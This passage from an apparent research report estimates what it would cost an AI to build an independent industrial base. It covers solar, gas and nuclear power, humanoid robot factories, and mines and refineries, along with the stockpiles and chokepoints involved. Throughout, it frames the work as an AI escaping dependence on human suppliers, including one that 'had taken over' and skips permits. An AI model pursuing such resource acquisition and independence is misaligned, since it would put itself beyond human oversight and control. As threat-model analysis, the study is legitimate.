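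Diesel generators are much cheaper for this job. Newkirk and colleagues price them at $800 per kilowatt, or about $0.9 billion for 1 GW after adjusting for inflation. The generators can run for as long as the fuel lasts, and an AI could stockpile that fuel because they would use only a small amount each year. Another option is to make hydrogen in summer, store it in salt caverns, and burn it or use it in fuel cells in winter. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* estimates that this saves a 1 GW site $1.1 billion a year compared with using batteries alone.

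The AI could also shut down some of its computers when power is short. Losing 2% of the output of a $50 billion data center is like wasting $1 billion of equipment, which is roughly the cost of the generators. Chip factories should get backup power first, because a power cut can ruin wafers that have spent weeks in production. Samsung's factory in Austin lost power during the Texas freeze of February 2021 and needed more than a month to recover.

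Less sunny places cost more. For a data center in eastern Colorado with a design load of 57 megawatts, Newkirk and colleagues find that 99% reliability takes 399 megawatts of panels and 1,188 megawatt-hours of batteries. The data center draws only about 45 megawatts on average, so each steady kilowatt needs about 9 kilowatts of panels and 26 kilowatt-hours of batteries. With batteries at $200 per kilowatt-hour, that comes to $14,800 per kilowatt. (Anyone reusing the study's inputs should note that it lists batteries at $826 per kilowatt-hour. Its results make sense only if that is the price per kilowatt of a four-hour battery, or about $207 per kilowatt-hour.)

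Solar panels, batteries and computers all use direct current, so converting the power to alternating current and back wastes money and energy, as Vernon points out in *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*. *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers* finds that an all-direct-current system costs 17% less on average.

### What a solar-powered base still depends on

Solar plants take one to two years to build, according to TaiyangNews' *IRENA Says 24/7 Renewables Now Cost-Competitive*, and Newkirk and colleagues use two years. One of their experts expected a large order of battery materials to take 12 months to arrive from the existing supply chain, which is mostly Chinese. Setting up a new source from scratch would take 18 to 36 months.

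The 18 GW of solar panels for the whole reference case would cover about 300 square kilometers, at the 4.17 acres per megawatt that Newkirk and colleagues use. Desert land is cheap enough that this hardly changes the total cost.

Newkirk and colleagues assume that a solar plant's batteries need replacing after 13 years and its panels after 25. An AI with a new solar plant would run out of working processors long before it needed new batteries. Solar therefore gives an AI more time to build up the rest of its industry, even though it costs more than gas at first.

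### The 2024 study of off-grid solar

The best-known case for solar-powered data centers is a December 2024 white paper, "Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough", by five researchers at Paces, Scale Microgrids and Stripe. According to pv magazine USA's summary, *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024), a system that got 44% of its energy from solar cost about the same as gas turbines alone, and one that got 90% cost somewhat more. The white paper found enough suitable land in the US Southwest for 1,200 GW of data centers.

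A 2025 summary in North American Clean Energy put the extra cost of the 90% system at $23 per megawatt-hour and the construction time at 12 to 18 months. Paces and Scale Microgrids both work on projects like these, so they have an interest in the figures, but later government and academic estimates make them look reasonable.

Batteries have become much cheaper since then. Dardour and Zamora's figures imply that battery prices fell from about $200 to $140 per kilowatt-hour during 2025. If the 90% system has 14 kilowatt-hours of batteries per kilowatt, that saves $840 per kilowatt. Spread over the batteries' life, the saving is about $10 per megawatt-hour, nearly half of the extra cost. Tariffs could reduce the saving in the United States, but longer waits for turbines also make gas less attractive.

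Newkirk and colleagues, who built on this study, also estimated the cost of waiting for power. In southeastern Colorado, power from their direct-current solar design costs 18.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and power from gas costs 16.3 cents. Adding the value of computing lost during construction raises solar to 63 cents and gas to 116 cents. This makes solar look better than it should, because the calculation assumes the owner buys the chips at the start and leaves them idle until the power arrives. A sensible owner would order the chips later, but would still start computing later with gas than with solar.

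All the 2024 designs include enough gas generators to run the data center without solar power. A system that is 90% solar still burns gas or diesel for the other 10%, and an AI couldn't cover that from a stockpile for long. An AI preparing to lose its suppliers would want a solar share closer to Ember's 97% to 99%.

### Nuclear

Nuclear plants have the widest range of costs. The two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW, or nearly $16,000 per kilowatt, and took 11 years to build. China builds reactors for roughly $3,000 per kilowatt in five to six years, with an experienced workforce and a supply chain that makes the same parts repeatedly. An AI with capable robots might eventually match China, but its first few reactors would probably cost more.

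Only a few companies can forge the largest reactor vessels, so an AI that wanted many reactors at once would have to wait or build its own forges. Each reactor also shuts down for several weeks every 18 months or two years to refuel, so the AI would need a spare reactor or another power source. TaiyangNews' *Batteries Can Unlock '24/365 Solar Generation', Says Ember* puts the average cost of nuclear power at $182 per megawatt-hour, compared with Ember's $104 for nearly constant solar power in the sunniest places.

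The main advantage of nuclear power is that its fuel is compact enough to stockpile. A 1 GW reactor uses about 25 tonnes of uranium fuel a year, so ten years of fuel for 3 GW weighs about 750 tonnes. An AI could buy that in advance and store it at the plant. Once that ran out, it would have to mine and enrich uranium and make its own fuel rods.

| Route | Cost per firm kilowatt | Time to build | What it still depends on |
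|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | $2,300–3,300 | 4–6 years, or months with mobile turbines | Wells, pipelines and spare turbine parts |
| Solar with batteries | $6,000–15,700 | 1–2 years | New batteries after about 13 years, and some backup fuel |
| Nuclear, without spares | $3,000–16,000 | 5–11 years | Enriched uranium and large forgings |

### Low, central and high figures

| Item | Low | Central | High |
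|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW of data centers | $35 billion | $50 billion | $60 billion |
| 3 GW of firm power | $7 billion | $29 billion | $47 billion |
| **Total** | **$42 billion** | **$79 billion** | **$107 billion** |

The low power figure is for gas turbines at the lower of the two prices, with three spares. The central figure is for solar with batteries in a sunny place, plus enough diesel generators to supply the full 3 GW. The high figure is for the Colorado solar design with the same generators. Building 3 GW of nuclear reactors at Vogtle's price would cost about as much.

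The central figure assumes solar power because gas plants would leave the AI dependent on a steady supply of fuel. For an owned base that buys its gas, the figure should be about $8 billion instead. Data centers usually have backup generators already, so the diesel generators for the first gigawatt may be counted twice, which would overstate the cost by up to $0.9 billion.

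## Robots and the factories that make them

The reference case includes a million robots and a plant that can make a million more each year. The cost covers the robots, the plant that assembles them, and the plants that make their motors, gears and other parts. An estimate that counts only the assembly plant will be far too low, because a robot company can buy nearly every part from suppliers.

The prices are for humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people and can use tools and buildings designed for people. An AI would use other machines too. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects mostly robot arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and cranes, and arms on moving bases.

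### What is inside a humanoid

A humanoid moves its joints with actuators. Each contains an electric motor, which spins fast but with little force, and usually a gear that trades speed for force. Some use a screw to turn the motor's rotation into a straight push. According to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands, and the parts for a typical humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000.

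The table applies McKinsey's percentages to those totals. The low figures are the smallest share of the cheapest robot's total, and the high figures are the largest share of the most expensive robot's total. The split within the actuators is an assumption.

| Part | Cost per robot |
|---|---|
| Actuators | $12,000–90,000 |
| of which gears, screws and bearings (50%) | $6,000–45,000 |
| of which motors (30%) | $3,600–27,000 |
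| of which electronics and position sensors (20%) | $2,400–18,000 |
| Cameras, force sensors and other sensors | $3,000–30,000 |
| Computer and controls | $3,000–22,500 |
| Frame | $1,500–15,000 |
| Battery | $1,500–15,000 |

Car and electronics companies already make batteries, cameras and ordinary motors in huge numbers. The motors need rare-earth magnets, whose cost belongs under materials. Gears and screws are harder to get. Only a few companies make the compact strain-wave gears used in many robot joints, and even fewer make the roller screws for heavy loads. Making more roller screws also requires special grinding machines, which are scarce.

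Hands are the most expensive single item. *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most sophisticated hands easily cost more than $70,000. McKinsey usually counts hands under actuators and sensors, so they are not an extra row in the table. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) projects that by 2035 hands will cost $1,400 per robot and all the parts for an adult-sized robot will cost $11,000.

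Today's advanced robot hands last less than a year in heavy use, according to Roland Berger. At that rate, a million robots would need at least a million new sets a year. A million sets would cost $1.4 billion at the projected price of $1,400 a set, or $70 billion at $70,000 a set. The price and lifetime of hands could therefore matter more than the price of the rest of the robot.

### What robots sell for

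The Chinese company Unitree sold its humanoid robots for an average of about $25,000 in 2025, down from $85,000 in 2023, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). Its gross margin on them in 2025 was 63% (郑, 2026, *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*), so each robot cost an average of about $9,000 to make.

But these are mostly small robots for research and display. The child-sized G1 sells for around $13,500, while Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. Bezold and colleagues say that cheap motors and gears are good enough for demonstrations but not for industrial work, and that high-quality ones can cost ten times as much. A full-sized robot that can work in a factory all day will probably cost well over $9,000 to make, at least until companies make many more of them.

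### Capacity, deliveries and paid work

Announcements about robots often mix up three very different numbers: how many robots a factory could make, how many robots customers have received, and how many of those do useful work.

| Maker | Announced capacity per year | Built or delivered | Known industrial work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | – | Over 5,500 delivered in 2025 | Very little |
| AgiBot | – | 9,700 shipped in the first half of 2026 | – |
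| UBTECH | 10,000 | 1,000 of its Walker S2 model by December 2025 | Moving and sorting parts at a Dongfeng car plant |
| Tesla | 1 million in Fremont; 10 million planned in Texas | – | Trials in Tesla's own factories |
| Figure | 12,000 at first | – | Loading machines at BMW's plant in Spartanburg |
| Hyundai and Boston Dynamics | 30,000 | – | A pilot at Hyundai in Georgia |

AgiBot's 9,700 robots made up 43.1% of the world market, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), which implies about 22,500 humanoids worldwide in six months. The same article's figures for China imply about 18,000 for the whole of 2025, so the rate of production has more than doubled, though the two counts come from different sources.

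Tesla has by far the largest plans. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a Texas factory that had most of its steel frame by September 2026. Tesla doesn't expect to sell Optimus to outside customers before 2027.

Few of the humanoid robots sold so far do industrial work. In the first nine months of 2025, Unitree got three-quarters of its humanoid revenue from research and education and less than 5% from factories or other industrial work (Chen 2026, *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever*). If industrial customers paid the average price, they bought fewer than 275 of the 5,500 robots delivered that year. Chen adds that at least half of what Unitree calls "industry" is robots giving guided tours at companies.

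Chinese regulators are examining whether robot makers' revenue from state-backed projects reflects real commercial demand, according to *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

### What a robot plant costs

Unitree's factory shows how little an assembly plant can cost. At the end of 2025, all of its machinery had a book value of about $1.7 million. It made almost 32,000 robots that year, most of them robot dogs, which works out to about $50 of machinery for each robot made that year. That figure excludes the buildings and nearly all of its suppliers' equipment. Workers do most of the assembly by hand.

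Unitree sold shares to the public in August 2026. It plans to spend 624 million yuan (about $92 million) of the money on a manufacturing base, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). If the base made only as many robots as Unitree did in 2025, it would cost $2,900 per robot of yearly capacity. It will presumably make more, which would lower the cost per robot.

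Car plants give a higher estimate. Toyota and Mazda spent $2.3 billion on a plant in Alabama that can make 300,000 vehicles a year, or $7,700 per vehicle of annual capacity. Hyundai's complex in Georgia cost about $7.6 billion for the same initial capacity, or $25,000 per vehicle, but that includes a battery plant. A robot plant wouldn't need a huge paint shop or presses for car bodies, so its assembly lines should cost less than a car plant's.

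UBTECH's new plant in Liuzhou covers 14,000 square meters and makes a robot every ten minutes, according to NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Exame's *Tudo o que se sabe sobre a fábrica chinesa* (2026) calculates that 10,000 robots would take 1,667 hours at that pace. Running around the clock, the plant could make 52,600 robots a year, so 19 plants like it could make a million a year. They would cover about 270,000 square meters, and at $2,000 per square meter the buildings would cost roughly $500 million.

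A reasonable central estimate for the cost of the assembly plant is $3 billion, or $3,000 per robot of yearly capacity. The low estimate is $1 billion, based on equipment costing as much as the buildings. The high estimate is $8 billion, based on the plant costing as much as a car plant.

The parts plants would cost more. A million robots like Optimus need 28 million body actuators and 50 million smaller ones for the hands. Hesai, a sensor maker that has started producing robot joints, can now make 10,000 a month, according to IT之家's *禾赛科技 2026 财年第三季度归母净利润 8079 万元，同比增长 13.7%* (2026). Making the body actuators alone in a year would take 233 times that capacity.

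Batteries are a smaller problem. Current humanoids run for two to four hours per charge. At the 1 kW assumed in the reference case, a three-hour battery holds 3 kWh, and a robot working around the clock would drain it about 2,900 times a year. Lithium-ion batteries typically last 1,000 to 2,000 full cycles, so each robot might need two new ones a year. For a million robots, that comes to 6 GWh of batteries a year. Panasonic's $4 billion plant in Kansas has a planned capacity of about 32 GWh a year. At the same cost per GWh, 6 GWh of annual capacity would cost about $750 million.

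No one has published the cost of a full set of parts plants for humanoids. Assuming each robot has $20,000 of parts, and each dollar of yearly parts output requires 50 cents of buildings and machinery, plants supplying a million robots a year would cost $10 billion. Adding the $3 billion assembly plant brings the total to $13,000 per robot of yearly capacity, which is between the figures for the two car plants.

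### How automated existing factories are

When Chen visited Unitree in November 2026, the building where it makes actuators had one or two new automated lines. People winding copper wire on old-fashioned machines filled the rest of the floor. Unitree has posted a video of a humanoid doing assembly in its factory, but in its prospectus it calls this a pilot and describes assembly as "currently mainly manual".

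Unitree has little financial reason to automate. Labor was only 8% of its production cost in 2025, so halving the labor would save 4%. It expects a new motor line to cut the labor in each motor by 57% but the cost of one robot model by only 1.7%. Chen estimates that labor would be about 40% of the cost at American wages, so automation would be worth much more.

People still do some of the assembly at UBTECH's plant, which the company advertises as "robots building robots". Each robot has more than 2,000 screws, which workers tighten with the help of robot arms, according to Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*. Humanoids load and move materials, and driverless vehicles carry robots between assembly, testing and storage. Exame describes machines working with little or no human supervision.

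The best-known factories without workers make more standardized products. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has used robots to build other robots since 2001, in plants that can run for up to 30 days without supervision. A Philips factory in the Netherlands used 128 robots to make electric razors, with nine people checking the quality. Both companies still needed people to set up the machines, fix unusual faults and supply the parts. These jobs vary a lot from day to day, which makes them hard to automate with machines that repeat fixed movements.

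To become independent, an AI would have to automate these last jobs even if doing so saved no money. Current factories are weak evidence of how hard that is, because their owners have had little reason to try.

### How quickly a robot pays for itself

Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks by replacing labor that costs $30 an hour. At that wage, $30,000 buys 1,000 hours of human labor, which a robot working nonstop would complete in 42 days.

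This assumes that the robot works as fast as a person and never stops. At a third of human speed, it needs 3,000 hours, or 125 days. If it also spends half its time charging or waiting for repairs, it needs 250 days.

A short life raises the cost of each hour of a robot's work, as the table shows for robots that last one year. It doesn't change the payback time unless the robot breaks before it has paid for itself.

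| Robot | Payback time | Cost of work a person does in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's example | 42 days | $3.40 |
| A third of human speed | 125 days | $10.30 |
| A third of human speed, working half the time | 250 days | $20.50 |
| The same, but costing $100,000 | 833 days, so it never pays back | $68.50 |

Binder's conclusion therefore holds if the robot is slow or short-lived, but not if it is slow, unreliable and expensive. The hands alone could make the robot uneconomic, since a $70,000 set that lasts a year adds $8 to the cost of each hour, even if the robot works at full speed without stopping.

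The estimate also leaves out repairs, electricity and computing power. Electricity at 1 kW costs little, but computing power could matter more. Based on the figures in the data center costing, 1 petaflop/s costs about $14,000. Adding that to the robot's price raises the payback time in Binder's example from 42 days to 61.

For an AI without human workers, how much work its robots could do would matter more than wages. AgiBot has proposed measuring this by multiplying the number of active robots by the hours they work on their own and by their efficiency, according to 聯合新聞網's *智元上半年營收近百億 拿下全球人形機器人43%市占* (2026). A million robots working half of all hours in the year at a third of human speed would do as much as 730,000 people. That is about half the 1.5 million workers per gigawatt implied by Cotra's guess, so the reference case would need about two million of these robots.

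### Cotra and Lee on whether the robots will be good enough

Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon robots could do all this work. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra thinks the main problem with today's humanoids is their control software, as it was with self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies aren't good enough either. A human hand has a great many touch sensors, and a robot without them may struggle to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots can't learn from data on what a hand feels because we don't have the sensors to record it. She also gave the usual reply, that robots could make up for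 poor touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

One way to test whether a robot's body is good enough for a job is to have a skilled person control it remotely. If the person can do the job, only the software is missing. Binder notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s and now perform surgery through robots. Amputees also farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. This is good evidence that robots don't need human-like hands for most work. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after the machines they use were redesigned with bigger knobs.

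Lee's argument about reliability is stronger. A human body can work for decades, while a robot might need a new elbow motor after a week. Remote control doesn't help with that. Bezold and colleagues found in their own tests that walking humanoids overheat and wear, and that the wear makes them noticeably less precise.

If every robot in an all-robot industry broke down once a week and took another robot eight hours to repair, the fleet would lose about 10% of its time, counting both robots. That loss would be tolerable, but if each repair also needed a $500 part, parts would cost $26,000 a year per robot, nearly as much as a new $30,000 robot. The robots would also have to be good enough at delicate work to repair each other.

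They also disagree about how fast the number of robots could grow. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. He points to Starship's delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still haven't. Cotra asks whether one should simply extrapolate if production keeps doubling every year. If it did, starting from the 2026 rate of about 45,000 a year, production would pass a million a year in about four and a half years. After ten years, the total built would be around 90 million, close to Lee's lower figure. The reference case needs only a million robots, so their number probably wouldn't limit it.

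Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he is wrong. Shipments in 2026 count somewhat against him, but most of those robots aren't doing work that would test how long they last. Roland Berger partly agrees with each of them. It finds that software lags hardware by three to five years, but also that durability is a major problem.

Besides humanoids, Cotra's forecast takes into account small, self-copying machines, based partly on biology, that she thinks a superintelligent AI could invent. Lee doubts this would happen quickly. Cotra's forecast for ordinary robots alone would presumably be later than 10 years, so she and Lee may disagree about robots somewhat less than their headline numbers suggest.

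### Low, central and high figures

| Item | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million robots | $20 billion | $30 billion | $100 billion |
| Assembly plant | $1 billion | $3 billion | $8 billion |
| Parts plants | $4 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| **Total** | **$25 billion** | **$43 billion** | **$138 billion** |

The low price is Tesla's reported target of $20,000 per robot, and the central price is Binder's $30,000. The high price of $100,000 is for robots with expensive hands and actuators. For the parts plants, the low figure is based on $11,000 of parts per robot and 40 cents of capital per dollar of output, and the high figure is based on $30,000 of parts and a dollar of capital.

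An AI could save money by buying only enough robots to start the plant and making the rest itself at production cost. An owned base could also buy its parts instead of building parts plants, which would reduce the central total to $33 billion. The totals don't include replacement hands and batteries, which are running costs.

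## Mines, refineries and purified materials

The price of a solar panel or a robot includes the cost of the metals in it, so an owned base pays for its materials when it buys its equipment. A more independent base has to build its own mines and refineries.

| Use | Materials |
|---|---|
| Power and wiring | Copper, aluminum |
| Batteries | Lithium, graphite |
| Motors | Rare earths for magnets, mainly neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium |
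| Chips | Silicon, plus gallium and germanium for some special types |
| Growing silicon crystals | High-purity quartz, for the crucibles that hold the molten silicon |
| Chip manufacturing | Process gases such as helium, neon and fluorine compounds |
| Buildings and frames | Steel, cement, glass |

The reference case needs only a small share of what the world produces. In the US Geological Survey (USGS) output figures, *Copper* (Flanagan 2026) puts world refinery output at 29 million tonnes in 2025, and *Lithium* (Jaskula 2026) puts world mine output outside the United States at about 290,000 tonnes. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston 2026) estimates that the United States imported 100 tonnes of heavy rare earths, the group that includes dysprosium and terbium.

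| Material | Needed for the reference case | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 150,000 tonnes | 0.5% of world refinery output |
| Lithium | 5,100 tonnes | 1.8% of world mine output |
| Dysprosium | 90 tonnes a year | About equal to US imports of all heavy rare earths |
| Chip-grade silicon | 300 tonnes a year | 1.5% of one large plant's capacity |
| High-purity quartz | 50 tonnes a year | Two or three truckloads |

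These amounts are estimates. The copper figure is based on 27 tonnes per megawatt of data centers, 4 tonnes per megawatt of solar panels, 0.8 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of batteries and 10 kilograms per robot. The lithium figure is based on 0.1 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of batteries. Each robot has 3 kilograms of magnets, of which 3% is dysprosium. The silicon figure is a little over twice the weight of the finished wafers, because sawing and polishing waste much of the silicon. Each 300 kilograms of silicon uses up a 50-kilogram crucible.

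At 2025 prices the copper and lithium are worth about $1.7 billion, only 2% of the $79 billion for data centers and power plants.

### What a mine or refinery costs

| Project | Capital cost | Yearly output | Cost per tonne of yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quellaveco copper mine, Peru | $5.5 billion | 300,000 tonnes | $18,000 |
| Thacker Pass lithium mine and plant, Nevada | $2.9 billion | 40,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate | $73,000 |
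| Eneabba rare-earth refinery, Australia | $1.2 billion | 17,500 tonnes of mixed oxides | $69,000 |
| Wacker polysilicon plant, Tennessee | $2.5 billion | 20,000 tonnes | $125,000 |
| Sibelco quartz expansion, North Carolina | $0.2 billion | Not published | – |

Polysilicon is the purified silicon from which companies grow crystals for wafers and solar cells. The Wacker plant can make more than the reference fabs could use. By the rule that cost rises with the 0.6 power of capacity, a plant making only 300 tonnes a year would cost about $200 million, or $670,000 per tonne of annual capacity. That is over five times the full-size plant's cost per tonne, but the total is still tiny compared with the cost of a fab.

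The cost of a mine also depends on its location. Quebrada Blanca 2, a copper project high in the Chilean Andes, needed a desalination plant on the coast and pipelines about 160 kilometers long. Its estimated cost rose from $4.7 billion to about $8.7 billion during construction. A copper smelter and refinery can be much cheaper than a mine. Adani's plant in Gujarat, India, which can produce 500,000 tonnes a year, cost about $1.2 billion, or $2,400 per tonne of annual capacity.

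Costs per tonne are likely to rise. The International Energy Agency's *Outlook for key minerals* estimates that mining needs about $500 billion of new capital by 2040, partly because the remaining ore is of lower quality.

### How long they take

Vespignani and Smyth (2024) cite an IEA estimate that some critical minerals take up to 12.5 years to go from exploration to production. Individual projects can take far longer. Anglo American bought the Quellaveco deposit in 1992 and produced its first copper there in 2022. Chevron found lithium around Thacker Pass in the 1970s, and the current owner planned to finish the mine in late 2027. Rare earths were discovered at Mount Weld in Australia in the 1980s, and the mine's processing plant produced its first output in 2011.

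Most of that time went on exploration, permits, disputes over water and waiting for better copper prices. Quellaveco took about four years to build once Anglo American approved it in 2018. An AI that had taken over could skip the permits, ignore the prices and choose a deposit that geologists had already drilled. Construction would still take around four years, which is most of the five to seven years that its processors last.

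Building a refinery doesn't require discovering a deposit first. Wacker took about five years to build its Tennessee plant, and Iluka, the owner of Eneabba, scheduled about the same time for its refinery, from approval in 2022 to startup.

### Who controls the supply

Mining is usually less concentrated than refining.

- **Copper.** Chile mined 23% of the world's copper in 2025, but China refined 48% of it, by Flanagan's figures.
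- **Lithium.** Australia mined 32% and China 21%. According to IISD's *Commodity Profile Lithium* (2026), the five largest companies together mined 48%. For lithium hydroxide, a refined form used in batteries, Langford puts the combined share of China and Chile at about 75%.
- **Rare earths.** China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes, according to Light Metal Age, or 69%. It also processed nearly 90%, Mining Technology reports.
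- **Chip-grade polysilicon.** A handful of companies make it, led by Wacker of Germany and Hemlock of the United States. Wacker says that about half of all chips start from its silicon.
- **High-purity quartz.** Goodin (2025), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, counts two US producers, both around the small town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Most of the world's crucible-grade quartz comes from there.

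China comes closest to producing every mineral. In 2023 it produced 74 of the 77 mineral commodities that the USGS tracks, according to USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries*. In 2025 the United States imported all of its supply of 13 of the 60 minerals it considers critical, according to American Ceramic Society Bulletin's *US continues strengthening domestic supply chains to reduce reliance on foreign sources*.

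### Why refining is harder to replace

Rare earths are the clearest example of the problem. The United States mined 51,000 tonnes of them in 2025, more than any country except China. But Johnston found that no American company produced heavy rare earths in sustained commercial quantities, and all US imports of terbium compounds and metals came from China.

Rare earths aren't especially rare. They are hard to separate because they occur together in the same minerals and behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Turning the ore into a magnet takes six main steps:

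1. A mill crushes the ore and floats off the rare-earth minerals as a concentrate. Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* lists bastnaesite, monazite and loparite as the main minerals, along with some clays.
2. A chemical plant breaks down the concentrate with hot sulfuric acid or caustic soda, so that the rare earths dissolve in water.
3. The plant removes unwanted elements, including iron and radioactive thorium.
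4. It stirs the solution together with an oily liquid containing a chemical that binds slightly more strongly to heavier rare earths. The two liquids settle into layers, with slightly more of the heavier elements in the oily one. The plant repeats this in long rows of tanks.
5. Acid washes each separated element back into water. The plant then turns it into a solid and heats it to make a pure oxide.
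6. A metal plant converts the oxide to metal, and a magnet plant mixes it with iron and boron, grinds the alloy to powder, presses it in a magnetic field and bakes it.

Step 4 is long because each round of mixing separates the elements only slightly. Suppose one round changes the ratio of two neighboring elements by a factor of 1.5. To get both 99.9% pure, the plant has to change the ratio by a factor of about a million, which takes at least 34 rounds (1.5³⁴ ≈ 1 million). Real plants use several times the minimum for each pair, and there are more than a dozen rare earths to separate. A large plant can have over a thousand tanks and take months to reach steady operation, so testing a change is slow.

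The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) gives similar reasons for refining in general. Few companies outside the leading country make the equipment, and it takes a long time to tune a process until its output is pure enough. For one step that improves the heat resistance of magnets, only one company outside China makes the equipment, and it reportedly costs more than ten times as much as the Chinese equipment.

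But a process can be concentrated in one country without being difficult. China has half the world's copper smelting capacity, yet smelters elsewhere ran at less than 70% of capacity in 2025 because they couldn't get enough copper concentrate at a profitable price. According to the IEA, the benchmark fee for smelting copper fell to zero in 2026. An AI could smelt copper with well-known technology even if the fee stayed at zero.

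Chip-grade silicon is harder to make. A plant turns crude silicon into a gas, distills it repeatedly, and deposits it on hot rods. The product can have as little as one foreign atom in 100 billion, so any pipe, seal or glove could contaminate it. The silicon is then melted in a quartz crucible, which slowly dissolves into it, so any impurities in the quartz end up in the crystal. The American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing* calls Spruce Pine's quartz the purest natural quartz known, at 99.999% silica.

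### Whether materials set a floor on cost

However clever its engineering, an AI can't build an industry for less than the cost of the materials, but that minimum is low. The IEA estimates that critical minerals make up about 3% of the price of an average electric car, and that tripling rare-earth prices would raise the cost of a car by 0.1%.

Binder makes the same point about a fully automated economy, in which mining would be only about 1% of output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a different measure and puts mining at about 4% of the supply chain for new capital goods. At normal mining costs, the paper's model of growth by reinvestment gives a growth rate of 0.788 per year, so the economy doubles every 10.6 months. The table converts the paper's other growth rates into doubling times in months for mines and wells that need 2 to 20 times as much capital for the same output.

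| Sector | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 11.4 | 14.3 | 20.3 | 35.7 |
| Coal | 10.6 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| Other nonmetallic minerals | 10.7 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 12.6 |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 10.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 | 12.9 |
| All combined | 12.0 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 50.1 |

The table has no column for tripled costs, but interpolating between its columns suggests that tripling the capital needed for all metal mining would lengthen the doubling time from 10.6 months to about 10.9. Tripling the capital needed for oil and gas would lengthen the doubling time to a little over 12 months.

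Oil is the worst case because the world has already used about half of what it can recover. Binder estimates that building a second copy of today's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the remaining 1,500 billion barrels. A reader replied that companies can make oil from coal or gas, and Binder agreed that substitutes exist. The reference case hardly needs oil because it runs on solar power.

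Metals get more expensive because the ore gets poorer. Halving the copper content of ore, for example, means digging up twice as much rock for each tonne of copper. The average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5%. Binder estimates that in an economy five times as large, copper mines would need twice as much capital per tonne. Below about 0.1%, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock and takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract. Before ore got that poor, builders would switch to aluminum for most wiring, although motors wound with aluminum are about 1.3 times larger.

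### Small inputs with no easy substitute

Averages like these can hide a shortage. An input-output table records each input by its dollar value, and the quartz for the reference case costs perhaps $500,000 a year. If the price rose a hundredfold, the fabs would pay about $50 million more a year, which they could easily afford. But without quartz or a substitute, they would soon run out of new wafers. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepts that the model could miss a chip bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector.

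In April 2025 China restricted exports of seven rare earths, and some carmakers had to cut or stop production, although rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value. China added further controls in October, then suspended them for a year. The IEA estimates that the October controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk if they took full effect.

Dependencies can also be indirect. Refiners use sulfuric acid to process copper, lithium and rare earths, and they make much of the acid from sulfur that oil and gas companies remove from fuel. When war in the Middle East disrupted sulfur exports in 2026, acid became the largest cost in some mineral processing. The war also disrupted helium production in Qatar, which affected chipmakers. A closed base that ran entirely on solar power would need other sources of sulfur and helium.

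Most of these inputs have substitutes, but they cost more or work less well. Crucible makers can use synthetic silica instead of the best natural quartz, and motors can use weaker magnets made without rare earths. An AI could use these substitutes, but it would have to redesign and test the equipment before its supplies of the original materials ran out.

### Stockpiles and scrap

An AI could stockpile materials to delay the need for its own mines and refineries. At 2025 prices, ten years' supply for the reference case would cost about $250 million for dysprosium, $290 million for the lithium in replacement robot batteries, $800 million for neodymium and praseodymium, and $110 million for chip-grade silicon and quartz. The total is under $1.5 billion, much less than the mines and refineries would cost.

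The dysprosium might cost more, because Europe pays around five times the Chinese price and such a large purchase would raise prices. Governments also see value in stockpiles. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Global Critical Minerals Risks Became Realities in 2025* mentions a $12 billion US stockpiling plan from February 2026. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would have a net cost of less than $900 million a year for all countries outside the dominant supplier.

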